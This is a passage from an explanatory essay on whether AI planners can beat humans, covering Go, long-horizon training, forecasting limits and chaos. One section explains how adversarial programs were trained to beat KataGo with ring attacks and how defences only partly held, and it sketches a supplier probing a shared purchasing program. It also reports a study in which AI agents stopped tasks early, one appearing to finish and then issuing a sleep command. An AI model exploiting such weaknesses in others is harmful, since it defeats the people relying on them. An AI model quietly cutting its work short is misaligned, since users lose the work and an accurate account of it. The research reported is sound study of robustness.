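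Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small networks from scratch and ran them in a loop, giving them only the part of the record they needed at each step. The networks solved more than 99% of problems in Blocksworld and in a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top few. A version of the system also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of disks between pegs, with up to 20 disks. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. But the researchers had chosen the method for each puzzle and trained the networks to carry it out, so the results are strong evidence that a network can follow a known procedure for a very long time, but weaker evidence that it could devise one.

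### What a company or a government lacks

All of these successes depend on four conditions: the program has an exact model of what each action does, it can return to the start without penalty after a failure, it can simulate millions of actions quickly, and it has a clear goal, such as checkmate or a package delivered to London.

These conditions can hold even when a game involves chance and hidden information. Poker, like backgammon, is uncertain but not open-ended, and programs have beaten professionals at it without seeing their cards.

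A grocery chain has an exact model of its accounts but not of its customers. It can try a new layout in one shop before changing the other fifty, which is a little like having a reset, but it can't undo a signed lease. It can simulate its plans as often as it likes, but each simulation will include any mistakes in its model. Its goal is fairly clear, since most companies want profit, although Luna's shop showed that this goal still leaves much undecided.

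A government is worse off in nearly every respect. It can test a new benefit in one city, but it can't rerun a recession under a different budget. Its goals conflict, and its citizens disagree about which matter most. A program can't search for the best health policy until someone decides how many more months patients can wait for a hip operation so that others get cancer treatment sooner.

The lack of resets also makes learning hard. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated a million games of self-play to train each of their programs for a small 9-by-9 Go board. A single shop would need three million years to complete a million three-year leases, and each would provide only one final result to learn from.

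Both organisations do have smaller problems that resemble games. A manager can list nearly all the constraints on a delivery route or a staff rota, test a schedule on a computer before anyone follows it, and measure the result in miles or hours. These problems should be the easiest for machines, and a company could use machines to plan its van routes without trusting them to choose which city to enter next.

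*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a planner loses its exact model but keeps the other conditions. The benchmark has 327 simulated retail tasks and 1,665 software tools for looking up things such as orders and refunds. The AI agents couldn't see the whole list of tools, so they had to search for useful ones and work out which information would lead to the answer. Each task took about 25 turns.

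GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly when the tools it needed were available. Liu and colleagues then replaced some of those tools with ones that failed or misled, but always left at least one route to the answer. The score fell to 11.4% under the harshest version, which left only the longest route. Agents had particular trouble with tools that failed without an error message, such as one that reported the status of a refund as "tuna".

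Part of that drop comes from the longer route, which would be harder even for an agent that knew which tools worked. The test also can't be compared directly with the PDDL problems, because it used different tasks and a different model. Still, it was more forgiving than a real shop, because the agents could make any number of mistakes within 100 turns without upsetting a customer, and each question had one correct answer.

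### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Go meets all four conditions, and machines have been stronger than people at it for years. Even so, Wang and colleagues beat the Go system KataGo almost every time with a program that loses to amateurs.

Researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to defeat one particular opponent, against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could see what move KataGo's network would choose in any position, but not the network's internal settings. In the first attack, against KataGo playing without search, it tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

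Retraining the adversary exposed a much more serious weakness in KataGo. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect the threat until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

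More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games to the adversary. Researchers measure search in *visits*, which are roughly the rounds described earlier. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of its games to the adversary. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

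People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading Go programs. Unlike Shin, who played sound Go from a head start, these players relied on an attack that is hopeless against anyone who sees it coming.

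### Defences that only partly held

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where a ring attack had already begun. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2025) tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had been trained on more ring positions. They put their own version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender learned to resist it. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's usual network design caused the weakness. A vision transformer is a type of network that can relate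 distant parts of the board more directly.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with more such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
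| KataGo with more such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. But another attacker, trained further after the nine rounds, still won 42% at 65,536 visits. Human players see all these rings as much the same trick and find them about equally easy to escape. The network had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

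The December 2023 version of KataGo also had a weakness that didn't involve a ring. An adversary got it to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits, although the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

Ju and colleagues tried a more promising design, alternating layers that detect local patterns with layers that relate points across the whole board. Their network also played better Go in general. In positions from 24 recorded games by the original adversary, attacks had an estimated 24% chance of success, compared with 70% against a conventional network. But the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks. A harder test is to train a new adversary against the new network and see whether it finds another successful attack.

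### Why average strength doesn't limit the worst case

A program that beats every professional can still lose through a beginner's blunder, because its win rate is an average over the positions that ordinary opponents produce, and this average can hide a rare weakness. Suppose the program always loses once a certain kind of ring appears, but such rings appear in only one ordinary game in 100,000. The weakness lowers its win rate by a thousandth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. But an opponent who can create such a ring in nine games out of ten will win those games.

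Self-play doesn't reliably remove such a weakness. The program practises against a copy of itself, and if neither side tends to build rings, neither learns how to attack or defend them. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause, because the transformer program had a different network but the same training method and the same weakness. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and real training visits only a tiny fraction of them.

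Go is also too large for any computer to calculate a player's *exploitability*, the game theorists' term for its worst loss against a perfectly chosen opponent. A successful attack shows that the exploitability is at least a certain size, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the player is safe, because a better attacker might succeed, as happened twice with KataGo.

These attacks do require an opponent who wants the planner to fail and can practise against a copy of it. A grocer planning around the weather has no such opponent, but a supplier might become one. If hundreds of shops bought the same purchasing program, he could buy it too and privately test offers on it until it accepted one that was terrible for the shop. A human buyer who fell for that offer would probably refuse it the next time, while the program would keep accepting it until someone changed the program.

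## Why might that advantage carry over to open-ended planning?

Go has fixed rules and running a shop doesn't, so a program's record at Go proves little about how well it would run a shop. Several writers argue that machines should still come to outplan people at open-ended tasks like this. Some of their arguments show only that a better planner than a human could exist, while others give a reason to expect that one will.

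### Room above the human brain

Nothing suggests that human planning is close to the best possible. Sotala points out that several limits on the brain have nothing to do with how useful extra intelligence would be. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brains use a lot of energy, and neurons send signals at a limited speed. It would be a strange coincidence if planning stopped improving at exactly the level those limits allow. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain.

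Among humans, more ability seems to keep improving people's results. Sotala cites a 50-year study of over 5,000 exceptionally talented people. Even within the top 1% for ability, 32% of the most able quarter earned a doctorate, compared with 20% of the least able quarter. Doctorates are a poor measure of planning, though. People also rarely plan large projects unaided, so a machine has to beat a team with spreadsheets and records of old projects. The headroom argument therefore supports the possibility of a better planner, but it doesn't show how to build one or how much better it would be.

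### Larger simulations

Sotala also suggests how a machine might use that room. He divides expertise into recognising patterns and, in unfamiliar situations, simulating what will happen. Klein found that human simulations usually stop at about three causal factors. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables.

A machine could also follow many lines of inquiry at once. Sotala describes a superforecaster who had to judge whether investigators would find polonium in the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat's remains. He first checked whether polonium could survive in a body for years. Then he considered who might have put it there: Israel, a Palestinian enemy, or someone who contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Each possibility raised further questions, and he had to research them without losing track of the main one. A machine could give each question to a separate process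 and combine the answers.

Forecasters did better in teams, which is some evidence that this would help. After a year, teams' error scores were 0.05 to 0.10 lower than those of comparable individuals, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and the superforecasters scored 0.25. Team members still had to read much of the same material and write to each other about it, and copies of one program could avoid much of that work.

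More variables don't always help much. Sotala retells a case in which a professor predicted how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms. He used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, and he was right about a good deal. His main mistake was believing the government's promise to ruthlessly close unproductive plants. A model with ten thousand variables would have made the same mistake if none of them captured whether the government would follow through. Sotala reasonably takes the case as a sign that one more variable can add a lot of accuracy, but the planner has to know which one. He concludes that AI "could still substantially improve on human intelligence", and his argument supports this only as a possibility.

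### Looking further ahead

Russell (2017) argued in *3 principles for creating safer AI* that choosing what to do in the real world is still a decision problem, even though the world is bigger, more complicated and less visible than a Go board. Machines already look further ahead than people in Go. Once they can also understand everything people have written and have access to more information than people do, he argued, they should make better real-world decisions than people too.

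The first half of this argument depends on the machine's world model. A Go program can follow a line of play for dozens of moves because the rules determine exactly what each move does. A program planning for a shop has to estimate what each action will do. Suppose it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one wrong prediction makes all the later ones wrong. The chance that a 50-step prediction is entirely correct is 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 99% accuracy per step, it is 61%. The value of looking further ahead therefore depends on how accurate the model is, though replanning reduces the harm from mistakes.

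Language models also don't look ahead the way a Go program does. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) note that models learn to plan whole sequences during training but often seem short-sighted in use. They trace this to the difference between human prompts and a model's own text. In their experiments, planning grew stronger as the model's own output accumulated, which would make the first steps the least well planned. That would matter most when the first step is hard to undo, such as signing a lease. But the experiments involved generating random sequences and numbers, and language models have since written valid plans of more than 1,000 steps for problems with exact rules.

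Russell was more cautious in 2022, when he listed decision-making over long timescales among the areas that still needed conceptual breakthroughs. His earlier argument gives good reason to expect machines to outplan people wherever someone can supply an accurate model, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can supply one for a shop.

### Knowledge that never reaches the planner

The second half of Russell's argument requires the machine to have more information than people. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who opposed central planning, argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that much of it is never recorded in statistics. For example, a grocer may know that the man who buys six lemons every Friday is about to open a bar. Some of her knowledge is tacit, meaning she uses it but can't put it into words. The café agent Mona ordered eggs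 for a kitchen without a stove because it lacked information that everyone working there had.

In 1964, Hayek made the stronger claim that in a sufficiently complex system, nobody can fully explain what happened or predict what will happen next. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes how the law professor Cass Sunstein applies this to AI. He cites a contest in which 160 research teams used machine learning and years of data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. Their models did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein expects AI to struggle because, like central planners, it will never have enough data.

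That contest is no reason to prefer human planners, unless people would have predicted the same families better. Hayek was also arguing against a distant ministry, and a machine that runs one shop is much closer to the grocer's position. It can read every receipt and customer email. In a chain of fifty shops, it could interview all the staff on the same afternoon, while a manager from head office could probably visit three shops at most.

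A machine would still lack some knowledge. A supplier has good reason to hide his lowest price, and nobody knows how many people will buy lunch from a shop that has never sold it. These gaps limit human planners too. Hayek's objection therefore applies mainly to planning from a distance, and gives people an advantage only where they are on the spot and the machine isn't. Sunstein himself accepts that AI can sometimes forecast more accurately than people alone.

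### More cases than any career

A dam planner may see four dams finished in a career, but a machine can study the records of thousands. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman estimate that a typical worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year, and that future AI systems will train on about a trillion. They equate this to 5 million years of a worker's experience, but their own figures give 500,000.

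Reading about work can provide feedback, though it is a poor substitute for doing the work. Sotala notes that chess players improve by studying grandmasters' games, guessing each move and then checking what the grandmaster played. A machine could read a company's first two years of accounts, predict the third and check its answer. It can't check how the third year would have gone if the company had chosen differently. Businesses that failed early also leave thinner records than those that lasted.

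Copies can share what they learn, too. Russell expects every machine with general-purpose AI to have access to all human knowledge and skills. If a thousand shops used the same program, one shop's discovery about overnight fridge alarms could reach the other 999 the next day, provided someone built a way to pass it on. The copies would also share any blind spot. And the shops would still need 3,000 years to complete a million three-year leases, which is how many games of Go Ju and colleagues' programs had.

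Experience is the best reason to think that machines will probably do better, as long as there are many similar cases with recorded outcomes. Road building and choosing a site for a shop usually meet these conditions, but choosing a site for the first shop of its kind does not.

### Strategies without a precedent

The strategy scholars Felin and Sako argue in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* that past data can't supply a new strategy. Their example is Airbnb. When its founders proposed in the mid-2000s that travellers stay in other people's homes, no data suggested that the idea would work, and investors and hotel experts dismissed it. But the founders had a causal theory that people would stay with strangers if a company could match them well and create trust, for instance through ratings. They then ran experiments to produce the missing evidence. Felin and Sako call this "counter-to-data"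 reasoning and say that machines can't take over these steps.

They also cite a study of venture capital investors who use AI to choose startups. These investors favour companies that resemble earlier ones, and such companies are less likely to become major successes.

Some of Felin and Sako's other evidence is out of date. They point out that AI systems failed to match people on ARC, a set of puzzles that its creator kept off the internet so that models couldn't memorise them. Newer models are now far better at such puzzles. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle is much easier than inventing a company, but a system that could only repeat its training data couldn't do either.

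The Airbnb story is also a single success chosen in hindsight. A fair test would include the many founders who ignore the data and go bankrupt. An AI agent could also form theories and test them. For example, it could propose that office workers will buy lunch at the shop if they never queue for more than four minutes, then open a second till for a fortnight to find out. The investors in the study used software for a different task, finding companies like past winners.

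Felin and Sako are right that predicting from past data isn't enough for a new strategy, but they haven't shown that this is all machines can do. The harder problem may be deciding which of a thousand unlikely ideas deserves a trial that takes two weeks and a second till, because customers won't respond any faster to a machine's experiments than to a person's.

### Can anyone train a machine for long tasks?

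A machine also has to learn how to plan this far ahead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries sequences of actions, receives a reward when it succeeds, and adjusts itself to repeat what worked. Barak and Edelman point out that if every step might lead to a dead end and the reward comes only at the end, the signal the program learns from may shrink exponentially as the task gets longer.

| Steps in the task | Chance of success, 5% risk per step | Chance of success, 1% risk per step |
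|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1 in 5 million | 5% |

At a 5% risk of failure per step, a program would need about five million attempts to complete a 300-step task once. It can make that many in Go because it can reset the board, but nobody can open five million shops. Failed attempts also teach the program little. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) notes that an attempt that solves dozens of subproblems and fails at the last one still earns zero reward.

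One solution, suggested by the right-hand column of the table, is to practise on short tasks first. Suppose a program practises ten-step tasks until its risk per step falls from 5% to 1%. It will then complete 37% of hundred-step tasks instead of 0.6%, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of long tasks, that lengthening the tasks gradually can make the training needed grow polynomially with task length instead of exponentially. For example, doubling the length might multiply the training by four or eight, instead of squaring it. But this works only if long tasks use the same skills as short ones, and no ten-step task would teach a program to notice over three years that young families are replacing the neighbourhood's pensioners.

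Trainers can also reward partial progress. *Progressive Point Matching* uses a language model to extract intermediate points from a known solution and rewards the program for reaching them. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take over 12 hours. It raises the time limit in stages and uses another model to score the unfinished code against a list of requirements. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) instead changes the practice environment so that it gives more feedback.

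These checkpoints have to be close together. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) simulates tasks in which some checkpoints are missing, so that neighbouring stages merge into one. With ten options per step, the grocer had 400,000 sequences to consider when she split her plan into four five-step stages. If one checkpoint is removed, two of those stages become a ten-step stage with 10 billion sequences.

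Planning also requires a way to recognize progress. A programmer can test half-finished software, but a grocer's profit in her first month can be misleading, because she may have made it by neglecting repairs. A simulator would let a program start again any number of times, but Sotala observes that a machine can simulate people only as well as it already understands them, and needs outside data to discover its mistakes.

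AI agents now complete much longer software tasks than they could when Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, so training can overcome this obstacle when the work is easy to check. Their objection is still a reason to think progress is less likely, though not impossible, on strategies that take years to judge.

### Do machines share human failings?

Machines don't get tired, but they may still stop work early. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told AI agents to work on 222 tasks for set lengths of time. When given the longest time for a task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of that time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept to the set times much better, but in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then issued a sleep command. Stopping early was often reasonable, since a much longer run improved the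 score on only about a quarter of tasks.

The agents usually overestimated their own working time, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of forecasts were too long. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but their median runs took 13, 10 and 6 minutes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated their time by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds.

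This may be less of a strength than it looks, because the models learned from text about how long work takes people, and they work much faster than people do. An estimate that is too short for a person could easily be too long for a machine. The grocer needs to know when the builders will finish her shop, and neither study tested that kind of estimate.

Evidence on optimism in general is also mixed. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that a venture would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. The paper calls a model optimistic if the total is higher and pessimistic if it is lower. By that measure, 14 models were optimistic, and the two exceptions were both from Anthropic.

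But their measure doesn't match what a planner would mean by optimism. A model that gave 60% for success and 55% for failure would count as optimistic, although it exaggerated both. A model that gave every shop that was going to fail a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would get a perfect score of zero. The results do show that the models' probabilities are inconsistent, and that the inconsistency can change a great deal when a company trains a raw language model to be an assistant. That training raised the score of all four models tested from Meta's Llama family and lowered the score of all five from Alibaba's Qwen family.

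In another of their results, which is closer to the inside view, adding one encouraging or discouraging sentence about the people involved changed estimates substantially. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, estimates for the two versions differed by about 20 percentage points. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a founder with ten years in the industry probably has better odds, but a vivid detail can also distract from how rarely such ventures succeed.

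Users can pass on their own optimism as well. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested how models respond to messages containing biased reasoning, and found that the planning fallacy was one of the easiest biases to bring out. An owner who tells a machine that the refit will take only a month may get a one-month schedule.

A warning helps a little. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its score of 10. The inconsistency disappeared when they stated the actual success rate in the question, though this was an easy test because the models only had to repeat the number. Kahneman and Tversky proposed much the same remedy for people, and a company could have its software attach the record of similar projects to every request for a plan.

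## Does an unpredictable world cancel the advantage?

Barak and Edelman argue against machine strategists partly because machines are hard to train for long tasks. They also claim that better information processing helps less as the horizon grows. If they are right, even a machine that had learned to plan years ahead would gain little from that ability, and an AI would be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

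Barak and Edelman call a job short-term if people can judge its product on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term job produces strategies, which nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried them out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many short-term jobs. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a machine that can plan over years, but they doubt that it would plan much better than people do.

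Barak and Edelman's reason is that forecasts get worse with distance until they are no better than a simple rule. Suppose the grocer wants to know whether it will rain on the day of her street stall. If the stall is tomorrow, a weather model will beat her guess. If it is eight months away, the best anyone can do is look up how often it has rained on that date, and she can do that herself. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts worsen in much the same way. They also cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those that no model can, because effort helps only with the questions in between.

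Barak and Edelman's claim applies only when the machine's rivals have AI too. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. The first firm can already use AI for every short-term job, so the second can pull ahead only through better long-term strategy. Their claim could therefore be true even if a machine could outplan every executive working without AI.

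### Test scores and top jobs

Part of their evidence comes from the tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The table gives average scores in standard deviations above the mean. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the mean.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
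| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. Companies pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it helped.

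The figures don't support the claim very well. Chief executives' average score rises with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85, although the head of a large company presumably has to plan further ahead and deal with more people. The army's scale also stops at two standard deviations above the mean, so no profession could have averaged three.

A bigger problem is that leaders also need other qualities. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would explain the Swedish scores. Even without a trade-off, people chosen for many qualities at once average lower on each than people chosen for that quality alone. Suppose boards pick the best person in a thousand by their total score on 16 equally important and unrelated qualities, including intelligence. The people they pick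 will average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large companies. The scores are therefore compatible with intelligence helping executives as much as any other single quality does.

The point about pay assumes that boards can tell how much intelligence helps. But Barak and Edelman themselves say that success and failure can be hard to tell apart even in hindsight, citing Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric. If boards can't tell a good executive from a lucky one, they can't have learned that cleverer executives do no better.

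Human scores also cover a narrow range. In the discussion that followed the essay, Barak accepted that an IQ of 1,000 might change things in a way that the step from 120 to 140 doesn't, though he said there was no evidence for it. That is true, but nobody has ever had such a score, so the Swedish army couldn't have supplied evidence either way.

### How errors grow

A much better argument for the claim comes from the mathematics of chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error multiplies by roughly the same factor in every unit of time. If the starting error is E₀, the error after time t is E₀ × e^(λt), where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size A. Setting E₀ × e^(λT) equal to A and solving for T gives the prediction time:

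T = (1/λ) × ln(A / E₀)

Because of the logarithm, ln, even a large gain in precision extends a forecast only a little. If errors double every day, a forecaster who measures the starting state 1,000 times more precisely gains about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. To gain another ten days, she has to make her measurements 1,000 times more precise again.

Computing power doesn't appear in the formula. A smarter planner can still gain time by designing better instruments, correcting a faulty model of the system, or asking a less precise question, which raises A. But once its model is right and its instruments are as good as they can be, thinking harder about the same question gains no more time.

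AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works this out for a simplified pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round bumpers that have a radius of 2 cm and stand 5 cm apart. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them. Suppose the ball is a tiny distance d to one side of its expected path:

1. Because the bumper is round, the ball hits a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least d/2, with d in centimetres and the angle in radians.
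2. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves at least d radians off course.
3. Over the next 5 cm, the ball drifts at least 5 × d away from where it should be.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. An initial error E₀ reaches 2 cm, the radius of a bumper, within ln(2 cm / E₀) / ln 5 bounces.

| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
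|---|---|
| 0.1 mm, about the width of a hair | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 |
| 0.0000001 mm, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |

Each row is 1,000 times more precise than the one above it but adds only about 4.3 bounces. More rows wouldn't help, because at that scale quantum physics makes the ball's speed and direction less certain the more exactly its position is fixed. No planner can therefore predict this game for more than about 12 bounces.

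The formula still allows unlimited prediction in principle, since each improvement in precision adds the same amount of time. Weather may be less predictable than the formula implies. Errors in small whirls of air grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in detail adds less time than the last. Physics Today (2024) gives the example of a weather model that can predict seven days ahead. Halving the size of its grid boxes adds three and a half days, and halving them again adds one and three-quarters. If that pattern continued forever, the total would approach but never exceed 14 days.

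### The limits of weather forecasting

Weather is probably the best test of Barak and Edelman's claim, because it is chaotic and forecasters can check their forecasts every day. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the idea of a two-week limit on forecasts to 1966, when scientists found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates are a little longer. One study found that cutting today's errors in starting conditions to a tenth would allow skilful forecasts about 15 days ahead outside the tropics. Simulations with more detailed models gave limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and over 20 days within them.

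According to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, current weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when the historical average for the date is a better forecast. This is the levelling-off that Barak and Edelman describe. But within those 10 days, machines forecast far better than anyone can by looking at the sky, so skill can still matter a great deal before a system's hard limit is reached.

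*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, within this limit, AI weather models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need far less computing. Scientists had long doubted that a program could forecast well just by learning from past weather. By one estimate, it would need about 10^30 years of records, but the new models learned from about 40 years. Such estimates assumed that a program would search for past days that closely matched today's weather, so they didn't apply to neural networks, which learn in a different way.

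### Can forecasts reach a month ahead?

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They repeatedly compared each forecast with the actual weather and slightly adjusted its starting state to reduce the error. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days.

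Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the right starting states. They say that finding such states in real time is an open question. They claim that the states exist, and that a month of large-scale weather may therefore be predictable in principle. The starting state contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather that the forecast had to match, so they could not simply have stored that weather in it.

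But the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's mistakes as well as errors in the weather records. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but if the adjustments had only corrected the weather records, they should have helped both models more equally.

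A follow-up makes the result even harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by about as much. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. This method may separate real corrections from errors that offset other errors, though it also relies on knowing how the weather turned out.

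AI weather models may also be unreliable for studying the limits of forecasting. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather several times from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In a physics-based model, these tiny differences grew explosively during the first three hours, but in Pangu-Weather they grew as slowly as large ones. After three days, Pangu-Weather underestimated the energy of the differences by a factor of about 100,000. Anyone who used it to find the limit of weather forecasting would wrongly conclude that there isn't one. However, when the starting states differed by as much as today's measurement uncertainty, the model behaved fairly realistically.

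Newer models still have this problem. Selz and Craig (2026) tested Pangu-Weather and five newer models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Errors grew quickly at first in some models, but this growth came from numerical noise and, in some cases, depended on the type of computer chip. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models that produce a range of forecasts in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning*. Errors spread from small to large scales in all four, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

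Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing effect and the accurate forecasts have the same cause. The models learn from coarse data that leaves out small, fast movements of air. They learn how those movements affect large weather systems on average, without picking up the errors that the movements introduce. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather 24 hours per step gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed more realistic error growth but stayed skilful for only 2 days. In a much simpler simulated system, networks trained on every detail predicted the large-scale pattern about seven times worse than networks trained on coarse data.

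This weakens Sotala's argument that machines will plan better because they can simulate many more variables, since a planner sometimes does better by leaving variables out. It also means that a planner with an excellent record at ten days may badly misjudge how far ahead it can predict.

### Fast noise and slow trends

Critics of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that chaos destroys only some information about the future. Nobody can forecast the exact temperature in Stockholm on a particular day next January, but it will almost certainly be lower than it was in July.

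They argued that chaos theory works best for systems that vary within fixed bounds. A heatwave this summer, for example, has little effect on the temperature ten years later. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries instead of varying around an average, so a good decision today, such as a grocer reinvesting her profits, could have a larger effect in ten years than it has now.

The critics also pointed out that processes in the world run at different speeds. Fast processes settle into average conditions, and slower ones respond to those averages. The grocer can't know who will come in next Tuesday, but she can know roughly how many customers she gets in a week and that the neighbourhood is getting younger. She can plan for the slowest changes first, deciding what kind of shop the street will need in ten years, then what to change this year, then what to order on Monday.

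Barak replied that fairly simple rules best describe the predictable part of the future, and that over long periods the rest is noise. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so simple ones should predict better at long range. The long-range political forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues checked partly support him, since predicting "no change" was usually right for borders.

His reply applies better to using a simple rule than to finding one. AI Impacts argues that working out good rules of thumb, and when to apply them, is itself difficult. It says that as the horizon grows, the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence falls, but the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to. Flyvbjerg's figures for typical overruns are easy to apply, but he spent decades collecting them. A machine could search the records of many thousands of projects for rules that nobody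 has noticed. It could also look for signs that an old rule is about to fail, which is when relying on a simple rule does the most harm.

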